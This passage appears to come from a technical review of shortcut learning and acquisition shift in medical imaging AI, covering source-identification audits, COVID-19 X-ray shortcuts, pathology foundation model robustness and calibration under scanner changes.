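A model's accuracy can fall at another hospital for many reasons. Audits test for one of them directly by checking whether images or a model's features contain recognisable traces of their source. One method is to train a classifier to identify the source of each image. Another is to remove everything relevant to the task, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray, and train a classifier to predict the label from what remains. A third is to check whether images with similar internal features in a trained model show the same thing or come from the same source.

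Data that reveal their source make errors possible, but they don't prove that a model uses the source. People can tell a black-and-white photograph from a colour one and still recognise a dog in both. An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe either. If the background were constant, a classifier trained on X-rays with the lungs removed would do no better than chance, but a model trained on the full X-rays could still fail on another scanner, as the toy model did.

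### Naming the source

Torralba and Efros's "Name That Dataset" is the oldest of these audits. In 2011, the usual remedy for dataset bias seemed to be larger and more varied collections, and by 2024 researchers had them. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He trained a modern network to tell apart three huge image collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp). It identified the right collection for 84.7% of images it had not seen in training, compared with about 33% for guessing. Memorising the training images would not have helped with new ones, so the network must have learned patterns common to the images in each collection.

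Those patterns may come from the subjects of the images rather than from cameras or processing. For example, one collection may contain more landscapes and another more product photographs, which Torralba and Efros would call selection bias. The score combines both sources of patterns, which matters when interpreting the test's many later uses. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?*, the test has been applied to datasets for emotion recognition, self-driving cars and natural language processing.

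Brain scans allow a cleaner test because every image shows the same organ. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 1,880 MRI scans, which researchers had assembled from 41 sites to study Parkinson's disease, to identify the site each scan came from. One network received ordinary scans. Another received scans with brightness values adjusted to match a reference scan. A third received only maps of brain shape, which record how much each part of the brain must stretch or shrink to fit a standard brain.

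| Input | Site named correctly | Among Parkinson's patients | Among healthy participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scans | 85% | 75% | 93% |
| Scans with matched brightness | 85% | 77% | 92% |
| Maps of brain shape | 54% | 32% | 74% |

Matching the brightness did not change overall accuracy, so the networks were identifying the source from something more complicated than overall brightness or contrast. As a control, Souza and colleagues shuffled all the scans into ten artificial sites and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected by chance, so the networks had been using real differences between the sites.

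The 54% accuracy from brain shape is harder to interpret. Sites recruit different people, and age and disease both change the shape of the brain. In statistical tests, disease status and scanner type contributed to the accuracy of all three networks, and age contributed to that of the shape network. Scanner distortions can also cause errors in fitting a brain to the standard one, and the shape maps would preserve those errors. Site classification accuracy therefore reflects both acquisition shift and population shift.

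A network that diagnoses Parkinson's disease could exploit either kind of difference if the share of patients varied between sites. Souza and colleagues trained only site classifiers, so they didn't test whether a diagnostic network would do this. Rafferty and Rajan's classifier identified which collection a chest X-ray came from almost perfectly, but that result also doesn't show whether a diagnostic network would exploit the differences. Other work on brain MRI has found that being able to identify a scan's source doesn't predict failure.

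### Eight pixels of a leaf photograph

An audit that predicts the label from irrelevant parts of the image is a more direct test of the risk, because it checks for source-label confounding. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) cites work going back to 2008 that found label-predicting cues of this kind in widely used image benchmarks.

Confounding can occur even when one camera took every picture, as in PlantVillage, a collection of 54,305 leaf photographs. Each of its 38 classes combines a crop with a disease or a healthy state. The photographers placed each leaf on a grey or black background outdoors, in sun or under cloud. Researchers have reported networks with accuracies above 98% on this collection. One of these, by Mohanty and colleagues, scored 99% on PlantVillage but 31% on pictures from other online sources.

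Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, reduced each picture to eight pixels, taken from the four corners and the middle of each side. These pixels contain less than 0.1% of the background and no information about disease. A random forest classifier with default settings classified 49.0% of the test pictures correctly, while guessing among 38 equally common classes would give 2.6%. The same procedure on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds, gave 11.7%, while guessing gives 10%.

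This is probably because the photographers took pictures of the same class under similar conditions. If someone photographs a batch of potato leaves with late blight on one cloudy afternoon, the light that afternoon becomes a sign of late blight. The source then varies with the class, even when every picture is taken with the same camera.

Removing the background from a leaf picture does not remove all information about the conditions in which it was taken, because the light and the camera affect the leaf too. When Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds, their accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. To demonstrate that the leaf still carries information about the conditions, Noyan trained classifiers to predict the class of each picture from its blur, measured as a single number. They scored 11.7% using the blur of the whole picture, 10.0% using the leaf and 10.8% using the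 background.

The reasoning is sound, but the blur experiment supports it only weakly. The classes in PlantVillage differ greatly in size, and the largest holds about a tenth of the pictures, so a classifier that always named that class would also score about 10%. Disease also changes the texture of a leaf, which can affect measured blur. The unequal class sizes matter much less for the eight-pixel result, since its score of 49% is far above 10%.

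Noyan also describes a 58-class extension of PlantVillage that introduced further confounding, since 18 classes contained only field photographs and 28 contained only laboratory photographs. A network trained on it could rule out many classes just by recognising whether a picture was taken in a field.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) note in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* that research groups presented many networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays early in the pandemic, often with reported accuracies well over 90%. X-rays of the new disease were scarce, so many groups took them from one collection and the X-rays without COVID-19 from another, which is an extreme form of source-label confounding.

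DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice to study it. Their Dataset I combined 112,120 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, all taken at the NIH hospital before the pandemic, with 408 from GitHub-COVID, a collection that volunteers assembled from websites and figures in scientific papers. Dataset II, which was meant to be fairer, took its COVID-19 X-rays from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and its negative ones from PadChest. Both collections came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same team published both. The researchers trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

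| Trained on | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's predictive performance. This makes sense if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, because the part above chance fell from 0.49 to 0.26. It doesn't mean that the network made half as many correct diagnoses. Results were no better with the fairer dataset. Its two sources, PadChest and BIMCV-COVID-19+, shared a region, but PadChest came from one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and the two covered different periods, so confounding remained.

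The team tested other explanations for the drop in accuracy. Simpler models lost as much accuracy as the main network, so excess complexity wasn't the cause. The two datasets may also have defined a positive case differently, since X-rays chosen for scientific papers probably show more obvious disease than those of everyone with a positive laboratory test. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the accuracy gap remained.

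To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each pixel influenced the answer. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right. The style of these letters differed between the collections. The team also trained a pair of image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed letters and altered the borders.

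Saliency maps and generators can only suggest which features matter, so the researchers then edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The logit for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. The logit for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the probability was still 98.8%. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive X-rays. The logit rose from −11.24 to −4.77, a large change that still left the probability below 1%.

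Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the markers and shoulders clearly influenced these predictions. The edits show that a model used traces of the source, which a source classifier can't show. However, these numbers come from only a few X-rays and don't show how many patients would have received a different answer.

Some of these shortcuts could also work on external test data, a danger that Zech and colleagues had raised. In both datasets, for example, the shoulders were higher in the positive X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks trained on one dataset to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction the X-rays passed through the chest, could do so in the other. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both places, recognising men would improve a network's scores on both the internal and external tests.

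However, a shortcut transfers only if its link with the disease is also the same in both datasets, and the link with X-ray direction differed. In Dataset I, 40% of the images from ChestX-ray14 were front-to-back, compared with 26% of those from GitHub-COVID. In Dataset II, the figures were 5% for PadChest and 58% for BIMCV-COVID-19+. A network that had learned from Dataset I to associate the front-to-back view with health would have been misled in Dataset II.

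DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, since the networks lost about half of it on external data and shortcuts shared with that data probably account for some of the rest, but the team didn't measure how much. The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes that remain unclear.

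### Shortcuts that remain inside the lungs

Later audits confirmed that networks could score well without seeing the lungs. In *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning* (2023), networks trained on the Qata-COV19 collection had AUCs above 0.99 even when the researchers had cut the lungs out of every X-ray or covered them with a box. On another collection, BIMCV, performance fell sharply when the lungs were hidden. Networks trained on intact BIMCV images also worked on Qata-COV19, but those trained on Qata-COV19 failed on BIMCV.

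The opposite approach, keeping only the lungs, has the same problem that Noyan described for leaves. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) reports that removing everything else consistently made the source database harder to recognise, but that a strong bias remained.

Some of the remaining signal can come from contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, call these shortcuts intrinsic because nobody can crop them out and because disease is also visible through contrast. Their method isolates the two properties.

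1. The team took 46,894 X-rays without any finding from MIMIC-CXR and divided them at random into two halves.
2. They changed the contrast of one half, or in a separate run its sharpness, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. With no disease in either half, the network could learn only the altered property.
3. They applied the network to COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and months. It should not separate them, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56.
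4. They altered the contrast or sharpness of one class in the Henry Ford data and applied the network again. It now separated the classes perfectly.

A network that passed both checks could then be used to test other collections. On COVIDx, a public set popular with computer scientists, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, so a network trained without COVID-19 images could separate most positive from negative cases by image quality. On three collections assembled by medical teams, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. The contrast network could also distinguish real X-rays from ones that another model had generated from text, with almost no errors.

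Zhang, Griner and colleagues then trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford data and tested both on the three other collections.

| Trained on | AUC, own test set | AUC, University of Wisconsin | AUC, BIMCV | AUC, MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The COVIDx network had a perfect score on its own data but was close to guessing on data from other sources, while the Henry Ford network kept its modest score. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrast and sharpness, because COVIDx probably contains other shortcuts, such as markers. The team also resized ready-made pictures for COVIDx but converted original hospital files for the other collections. Every external test of the COVIDx network therefore involved a new kind of processing, but none of the Henry Ford network's tests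 did.

### Estimating the external score by shuffling pixels

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, turned the removal of content into a way of predicting external accuracy when no external data are available. They shuffle the pixels of each image at random. This destroys all anatomy, but leaves the number of dark and bright pixels unchanged. A network trained and tested on shuffled images can use only those numbers, which depend heavily on the scanner and its settings. If it still predicts the diagnosis, the researchers attribute its success to the source, and subtract the part above chance from the ordinary score:

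$$P_{\text{est}}=P_{\text{source}}-P_{\text{shuffled}}+0.5 .$$

All three quantities are AUCs. For MIMIC-CXR, $P_{\text{source}}$ is 0.85 and $P_{\text{shuffled}}$ is 0.63, which gives an estimate of 0.72 (0.73 with unrounded inputs). The true AUC on CheXpert was 0.73. The same procedure works for other data. The team shuffled the time points of heart recordings, and the words and letters of hospital discharge summaries.

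| Training data | AUC, same source | AUC, shuffled | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
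| Discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The shuffled scores are high, but when Ong Ly and colleagues tested the shuffled networks on shuffled data from elsewhere, the average AUC was 0.52, close to chance. Cues that reflected disease should have worked at the second hospital too. Pooling two X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, didn't remove the cues, and the shuffled AUC was still 0.61.

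The formula calls for more caution, because the data seem to be a weak test of it. The researchers report that the same-source score overestimates external AUC by 0.20 on average and that their estimate is 0.04 too low, but positive and negative errors partly cancel in the second figure. The estimate's average absolute error over their eleven comparisons is about 0.05. Guessing 0.70 every time would have given an error of about 0.06, since the actual external AUCs all lie between 0.58 and 0.77, although nobody could have known in advance to guess 0.70.

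The formula also assumes that a network trained on intact data relies on the same cues as one trained on shuffled data. The heart recordings are a counterexample. The shuffled network reached 0.88, almost as high as the ordinary one, so the formula predicted an external AUC of 0.52, close to chance, but the actual AUC was 0.70. The ordinary network had evidently learned something real about the heart, even though a shortcut would have worked nearly as well.

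### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Instead of auditing a dataset, researchers can examine the features of a finished model. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the *robustness index* for this purpose. For each image $i$, one finds the $k$ images whose features are most similar to its own, $N_k(i)$, and counts how many show the same biological class $y$, such as a type of cancer, and how many come from the same medical centre $c$. The index is the ratio of the two totals:

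$$R_k=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf 1[y_j=y_i]}{\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\mathbf 1[c_j=c_i]} .$$

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses $k=25$. Suppose that, of these 25 neighbours, the average image has 15 of its own class and 20 from its own hospital. The index is then $15/20 = 0.75$, which means the hospital shapes the features more than the biology does, whereas an index above 1 would mean the biology has more influence.

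That reading needs care, because the ratio also depends on the make-up of the test set. If the set had two equally common classes and ten equally large hospitals, and a model scattered the images at random, half of an image's neighbours would share its class and a tenth would share its hospital. The index would be 5, although the features would be useless. If every neighbour shared both class and hospital, the index would be exactly 1, no matter how strong the hospital's influence was. The index is therefore better for comparing models on the same images than as an absolute measure.

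De Jong and colleagues applied it to ten foundation models. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), only Virchow2 scored above 1, and a classifier could identify the medical centre from the features of nine of the ten models with 93–99% accuracy. The centre was easier to predict than the type of cancer. A pathology image carries traces of staining, surgery, laboratory routine and the scanner, so these signatures include more than the scanner effects that Carloni and colleagues measured by rescanning the same slides.

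De Jong and colleagues also connected the signatures to mistakes. When a classifier built on the features named the wrong cancer, the error could be traced to images of other cancers from the same hospital, which the foundation model had placed too close to the misclassified image. This is much better evidence of harm than the 93–99% figure, since a model could encode the hospital without this affecting the diagnosis.

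A later, larger benchmark, PathoROB, combines three datasets with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models and found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with none fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). More data often means more hospitals, so the correlation doesn't show whether quantity or variety helped.

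### Chest drains and X-ray machines in MedCLIP

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts in the intermediate layers of MedCLIP, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They left the model's image network unchanged and attached 17 linear probes at successive depths, each trained to detect a disease from the features at that depth. Earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts had suggested that a network picks up noise spread over the whole image in its early layers and a distinct object in its late ones, so a scanner's noise should appear early and a chest drain late.

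For collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14, the probes' confidence stayed low through most of the network and rose from the 13th of 16 blocks. One would expect this late rise if the network were detecting drains, but a sound model might show it too, because the lung itself is also a distinct structure. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. An older network had shown a much larger gap on the same data, 0.940 against 0.770. The smaller gap may partly reflect bad labels, since software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. The team inspected five such images, and three labelled as having no drain did have one.

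Pedersen and colleagues compared PadChest images from two makes of X-ray machine, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. For enlarged hearts, which were about equally common on both, the AUCs were similar (0.893 and 0.917) and the layers showed no sign of a shortcut. For collapsed lungs, confidence rose in the third block, early enough to suggest scanner noise. They caution that the Imaging Dynamics images also have a letter "R" in the corner, so the curves can't show which kind of shortcut was involved.

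For collapsed lungs, the probe's AUC was 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics images, but 0.875 on all of them together. Of the 82 test images with a collapsed lung, 78 came from Philips machines, while the healthy images were split almost evenly. In nearly half of the pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, therefore, the sick patient was imaged on a Philips machine and the healthy one on an Imaging Dynamics machine. The probe must have ranked the sick patient higher in at least 94% of those pairs to reach a combined AUC of 0.875, compared with 80% when both patients were on Philips machines. Zech and colleagues' pooled pneumonia test was inflated in the same way. With so few positive cases, the difference could be partly chance, and the patients sent to the two kinds of machine may also have differed in health.

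## How confident models are when they err on data from another source

A wrong answer does less harm if the model gives it a low probability, because a doctor then has a reason to check the case. A theorem shows that common networks can become almost certain of their answers on inputs far from their training data, but in experiments networks often become less certain as inputs get more unusual. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a model will give its wrong answers low probabilities on data from another source.

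### Two predictions about unfamiliar inputs

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks almost always give high-confidence predictions there. The cause is the near-linearity described earlier: if one multiplies an input by a growing factor $\alpha$, every logit eventually changes in a straight line. Unless the leading logits have the same slope, the gap between the largest and the rest grows without limit. The softmax function, which turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

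$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

then gives one class a probability close to 1.

Suppose the gap between two logits on this straight stretch is $0.5\alpha-1$. At $\alpha=2$ the gap is 0 and the network is 50% confident. At $\alpha=10$ the gap is 4 and the network is 98% confident. At $\alpha=20$ the gap is 9 and the network is 99.99% confident, although the larger input contains no extra evidence for either class.

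A brighter exposure roughly multiplies every pixel by a constant $\alpha$, but pixels have a maximum value. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that bounded inputs rule out arbitrarily high confidence. If the brightest pixels of a training image are at a third of the maximum, $\alpha$ can't exceed 3, and the confidence in the example can't exceed 62%. The theorem therefore shows that a ReLU network's design doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but not that another scanner's images lie far enough from the training data to make the network highly confident.

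Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency in experiments. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards a constant. That constant was close to the best guess one can make without looking at the input,

$$f^*=\arg\min_f\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal L(f,y_i),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the training labels. With cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives each class its share of the training data. If a share $q$ of the patients is sick and the model always gives the probability of disease as $p$, the average loss is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=q$.

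Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to separate it from the training data. The better that classifier did, the closer the networks' outputs were to the constant guess. Unfamiliar inputs produced smaller features in the later layers because they lay partly outside the directions to which the weights respond. Most of the output then came from the networks' offsets, which are the same for every input and alone produce an output close to the constant guess.

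Kang and colleagues describe this guess as maximally cautious, but how cautious it is depends on how common each class is. In CIFAR-10 the ten classes are equally common, so the constant guess gives each of them 10%, which is the least confident guess possible. If 95% of the training patients are healthy, however, the constant guess is "healthy, 95%", and a network that reverts to it makes a confident error on every sick patient.

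Measuring calibration may not reveal the problem. If 5% of the patients at the new hospital are also sick, the network is right 95% of the time and its ECE is 0, even though its answers no longer depend on the images. If the new hospital treats referred patients, 40% of whom are sick, accuracy falls to 60% and the ECE rises to 0.35. *Exactness at Inference* accepts the theorem and the experiments as correct under their own conditions. It calls the return to a constant the more dangerous behaviour in some respects, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

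A different training objective can make declining to answer the model's constant guess. Kang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict a reward of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A guess that ignores the image earns $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ on average, so declining is better, and the network declined more often as the researchers added noise. An ordinary classifier could not decline. The same rewards would fail in the screening example, where always answering "healthy" earns $0.95-0.05\times4=0.75$ on average. Always declining would be better only if the penalty for a missed patient exceeded 19.

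### Whether a new scanner is unfamiliar enough

Images from another scanner can be extremely unfamiliar by Kang and colleagues' measure. Rafferty and Rajan's classifier could tell chest X-ray collections apart almost perfectly, which corresponds to the top of that measure's scale. But a model doesn't necessarily make errors on images whose source can be identified, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can work well on images that score high.

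The exceptions that Kang and colleagues found are more informative about scanners. They trained networks to estimate age from photographs of faces. When they blurred the photographs, the outputs moved towards the constant guess, as expected. When they added impulse noise, which scatters stray bright or dark pixels, the features grew instead of shrinking and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. The networks estimated higher ages for noisier faces. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

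Scanners differ in both sharpness and noise. A network's output may drift towards the constant guess if a new scanner's images contain less of the detail that the network uses, but it moves towards a definite answer if the new background resembles a feature that the network uses, as happened in the toy model. We can only learn which effect is more common by measuring it on real devices.

### White blood cells from four sources

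Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, measured both accuracy and confidence. They trained a linear probe on the frozen features of each of 15 encoders, which had been pretrained on blood cells, tissue slides or ordinary pictures. They trained the probes to distinguish five types of white blood cell using 70% of the 10,298 suitable pictures in Acevedo and colleagues' Barcelona collection, and kept the other 30% as the home test set.

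The researchers then applied the probes unchanged to three other collections. MLL23 comes from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory, which used a Metafer scanner, and Matek comes from another Munich group, which used an M8 scanner. The Raabin-WBC images were taken with smartphones on microscopes. The main measure was *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the five cell types, which gives rare types the same weight as common ones. Six of the 15 encoders show the range of results.

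| Encoder | Pretraining | Barcelona | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Blood cells, mainly red | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DINOv2-B | Ordinary pictures | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
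| CLIP-B/16 | Pictures with text | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

Sharma and Tapadiva report a loss of 34–72%. The individual results in their full table range slightly more widely, from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for one version of DINOv2 on Raabin. All 15 encoders scored at least 0.98 on data from the training source, so that test could hardly distinguish between them. DinoBloom-L ranked first on that test but tenth on MLL23.

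DinoBloom's pretraining data included all three of the new collections, so its encoder had already processed images from those devices. The probe, which was trained on labelled cells from Barcelona only, still failed on the new collections.

Scores on test data from the training source may be too high. The public collections don't consistently identify patients, so the researchers split the Barcelona data by image, and cells from one patient could end up in both the training and test sets. The four sources also differ in patients, stains and perhaps labelling habits, not just scanners.

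On the new data, the probes' accuracy fell and their confidence became unreliable. The next table gives averages over the 15 encoders, and the figures for the new data are also averaged over the three collections. The last column is the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigned to the correct cell type.

| Test data and correction | ECE | Loss |
|---|---|---|
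| Barcelona | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| New collections | 0.35 | 3.20 |
| New collections, temperature fitted on Barcelona | 0.32 | 2.52 |
| New collections, class-balanced correction | 0.29 | 2.21 |
| New collections, class-balanced correction and Barcelona temperature | 0.25 | 1.77 |
| New collections, temperature fitted on the new collection | 0.07 | 1.21 |

A model that gave every cell type a probability of 20% would have a loss of $\ln 5=1.61$ on any of these collections. The probes' loss of 3.20 was about twice that, so by this measure their probabilities were worse than assigning equal probabilities to every type. A minority of extremely confident errors can dominate the average, since a correct type with a probability of 0.01% adds 9.2 to the sum, but the ECE also indicates overconfidence. If about half the answers were right, as the F1 scores suggest, an overconfidence of 0.35 implies an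 average confidence of about 85%.

The probes had therefore not reverted to the constant guess, which would have a confidence of about 33% because no cell type makes up more than about a third of the Barcelona pictures. This shows that a change of source in medicine can produce large, overconfident errors. It doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, who trained whole networks on the source data, whereas Sharma and Tapadiva trained only a final linear layer.

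A laboratory couldn't have used confidence to choose the best of several encoders. On MLL23, the rank correlation between an encoder's average confidence and its macro-F1 was 0.04, and on the other collections it was slightly negative. Confidence has also been a poor predictor of transfer in brain MRI.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* is the standard way to correct overconfidence after training. An engineer divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before applying the softmax:

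$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled data held back from training. For two classes with logits 4 and 0, the confidence is 98% at $T=1$, 88% at $T=2$ and 99.3% at $T=0.8$. Changing $T$ doesn't change which logit is larger, so the predicted class stays the same.

Fitting the temperature on Barcelona data barely improved the blood-cell probes' calibration on the new collections. The probes were already well calibrated on Barcelona data, so the best $T$ was close to 1 and the correction barely changed their probabilities. The Barcelona data contain no information about how overconfident the probes will be on other collections. Fitting the temperature on the new collection lowered the ECE to 0.07, but this requires labels from that collection.

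The correction needed only a few labels. In a separate run, Sharma and Tapadiva fitted the temperature on randomly chosen labelled cells from the new collection and tested it on the rest. The ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.17 with four cells, 0.10 with 16 and 0.09 with 32. A laboratory could label 32 cells in minutes. The corrected probes would still make the same mistakes, but the laboratory could see from their probabilities that it should not rely on them.

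This result may not carry over to rare diseases. If 5% of patients have the disease, a sample of 32 contains one or two sick patients on average, and about one sample in five contains none. The temperature would then depend almost entirely on healthy patients, and the sample could not show how confident the model is when it misses the disease.

### A correction without labels

Sharma and Tapadiva also looked for what change in the features caused the errors. Artificially altering stain and colour didn't reproduce the failure. This hardly changed DinoBloom's features, yet its probe failed on MLL23. The main measurable difference between sources was in the average value of each feature. When the researchers removed the three directions in which the sources differed most and retrained the probes, macro-F1 on new collections rose by 0.063 on average and accuracy on the home source stayed the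 same. The gain was small for DinoBloom. Its medium-sized version correctly classified only 16% of MLL23's lymphocytes and labelled 57% as neutrophils, while DINOv2-B correctly classified 82%.

The usual way to correct shifted averages is to subtract each feature's average in the new collection and divide by its standard deviation, but this fails when one cell type dominates. Suppose a feature averages +1 for neutrophils and −1 for lymphocytes in the original data, with the boundary at 0. A new scanner adds 0.8, which moves the averages to 1.8 and −0.2. If the new batch has equal numbers of each cell type, its overall average is 0.8, and subtracting that restores the original values. But if 80% of the batch are neutrophils, as may happen during an infection, the overall average is 1.4. Subtracting that gives 0.4 and −1.6, so many neutrophils fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

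The class-balanced correction first lets the probe classify the new cells and then gives each predicted type equal weight:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\operatorname{mean}\{x:\hat c(x)=c\},$$

where $C$ is the set of predicted types and $\hat c(x)$ is the type predicted for a cell with features $x$. In the example, $\bar\mu=(1.8-0.2)/2=0.8$ whatever the mix, provided the probe still gets most cells right. If the scanner added 4 instead, every cell would look like a neutrophil, and the correction would have only one type to average.

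The class-balanced correction raised average macro-F1 in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix, by 0.059 overall. The usual method lowered it in six, including the mixes closest to a real blood count. The class-balanced correction still made results worse in 29 of the 270 pairings of encoder and combination. Calibration improved less than accuracy. Even with the Barcelona temperature added, the ECE was 0.25, about 60 times its value on data from the training source. Sharma and Tapadiva therefore treat accuracy and calibration as separate problems that a laboratory has to check for each scanner.

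### From CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR

Temperature scaling fitted on source data did little for the blood-cell probes, but it raised the confidence of wrong answers on chest X-rays. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two network designs on 191,027 CheXpert images to detect collapsed lungs and pleural effusion. They fitted a temperature for each network and condition on CheXpert's validation set and tested the networks on up to 1,816 images from MIMIC-CXR. The AUCs fell from 0.91–0.94 to 0.81–0.86. The table gives the results on MIMIC-CXR before and after temperature scaling.

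| Network and condition | $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence when wrong, before | Confidence when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.805 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.820 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 70.2% | 74.1% |

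The ECE hardly changed, but the average confidence of wrong answers rose in all four cases. Dividing a logit by a temperature below 1 moves it away from zero, so the model becomes more confident in every answer, right or wrong, and the set of wrong answers stays the same. At $T=0.746$, for example, the confidence of a wrong answer rises from 72% to 78%. Since the four increases follow mathematically from the temperatures, the empirical finding is that all four temperatures fitted on CheXpert were below 1, because the networks were underconfident there, and that this correction did not help on MIMIC-CXR.

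The CheXpert validation set had only 202 images, and the team used the same ones to select the best version of each network, fit the temperature and measure performance on CheXpert data. If the 3.5% prevalence that Zhang, Lam and colleagues give for CheXpert describes this set, only about seven images showed a collapsed lung. A few unusual patients could have changed the fitted temperature, and a larger set might have given a value nearer 1 or above it.

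Small sets also tend to inflate the ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as errors in every group. This may partly explain why ResNet-50's ECE for collapsed lungs appeared to improve at the new hospital, from 0.080 to 0.022. Zhang, Lam and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher prevalence in MIMIC-CXR, which offset the network's underconfidence. The labels also differed, because the team counted every uncertain finding as positive during training but left uncertain cases out of the MIMIC-CXR test. Networks trained this way may overestimate the probability of disease on the remaining cases, regardless of which machine took the X-ray.

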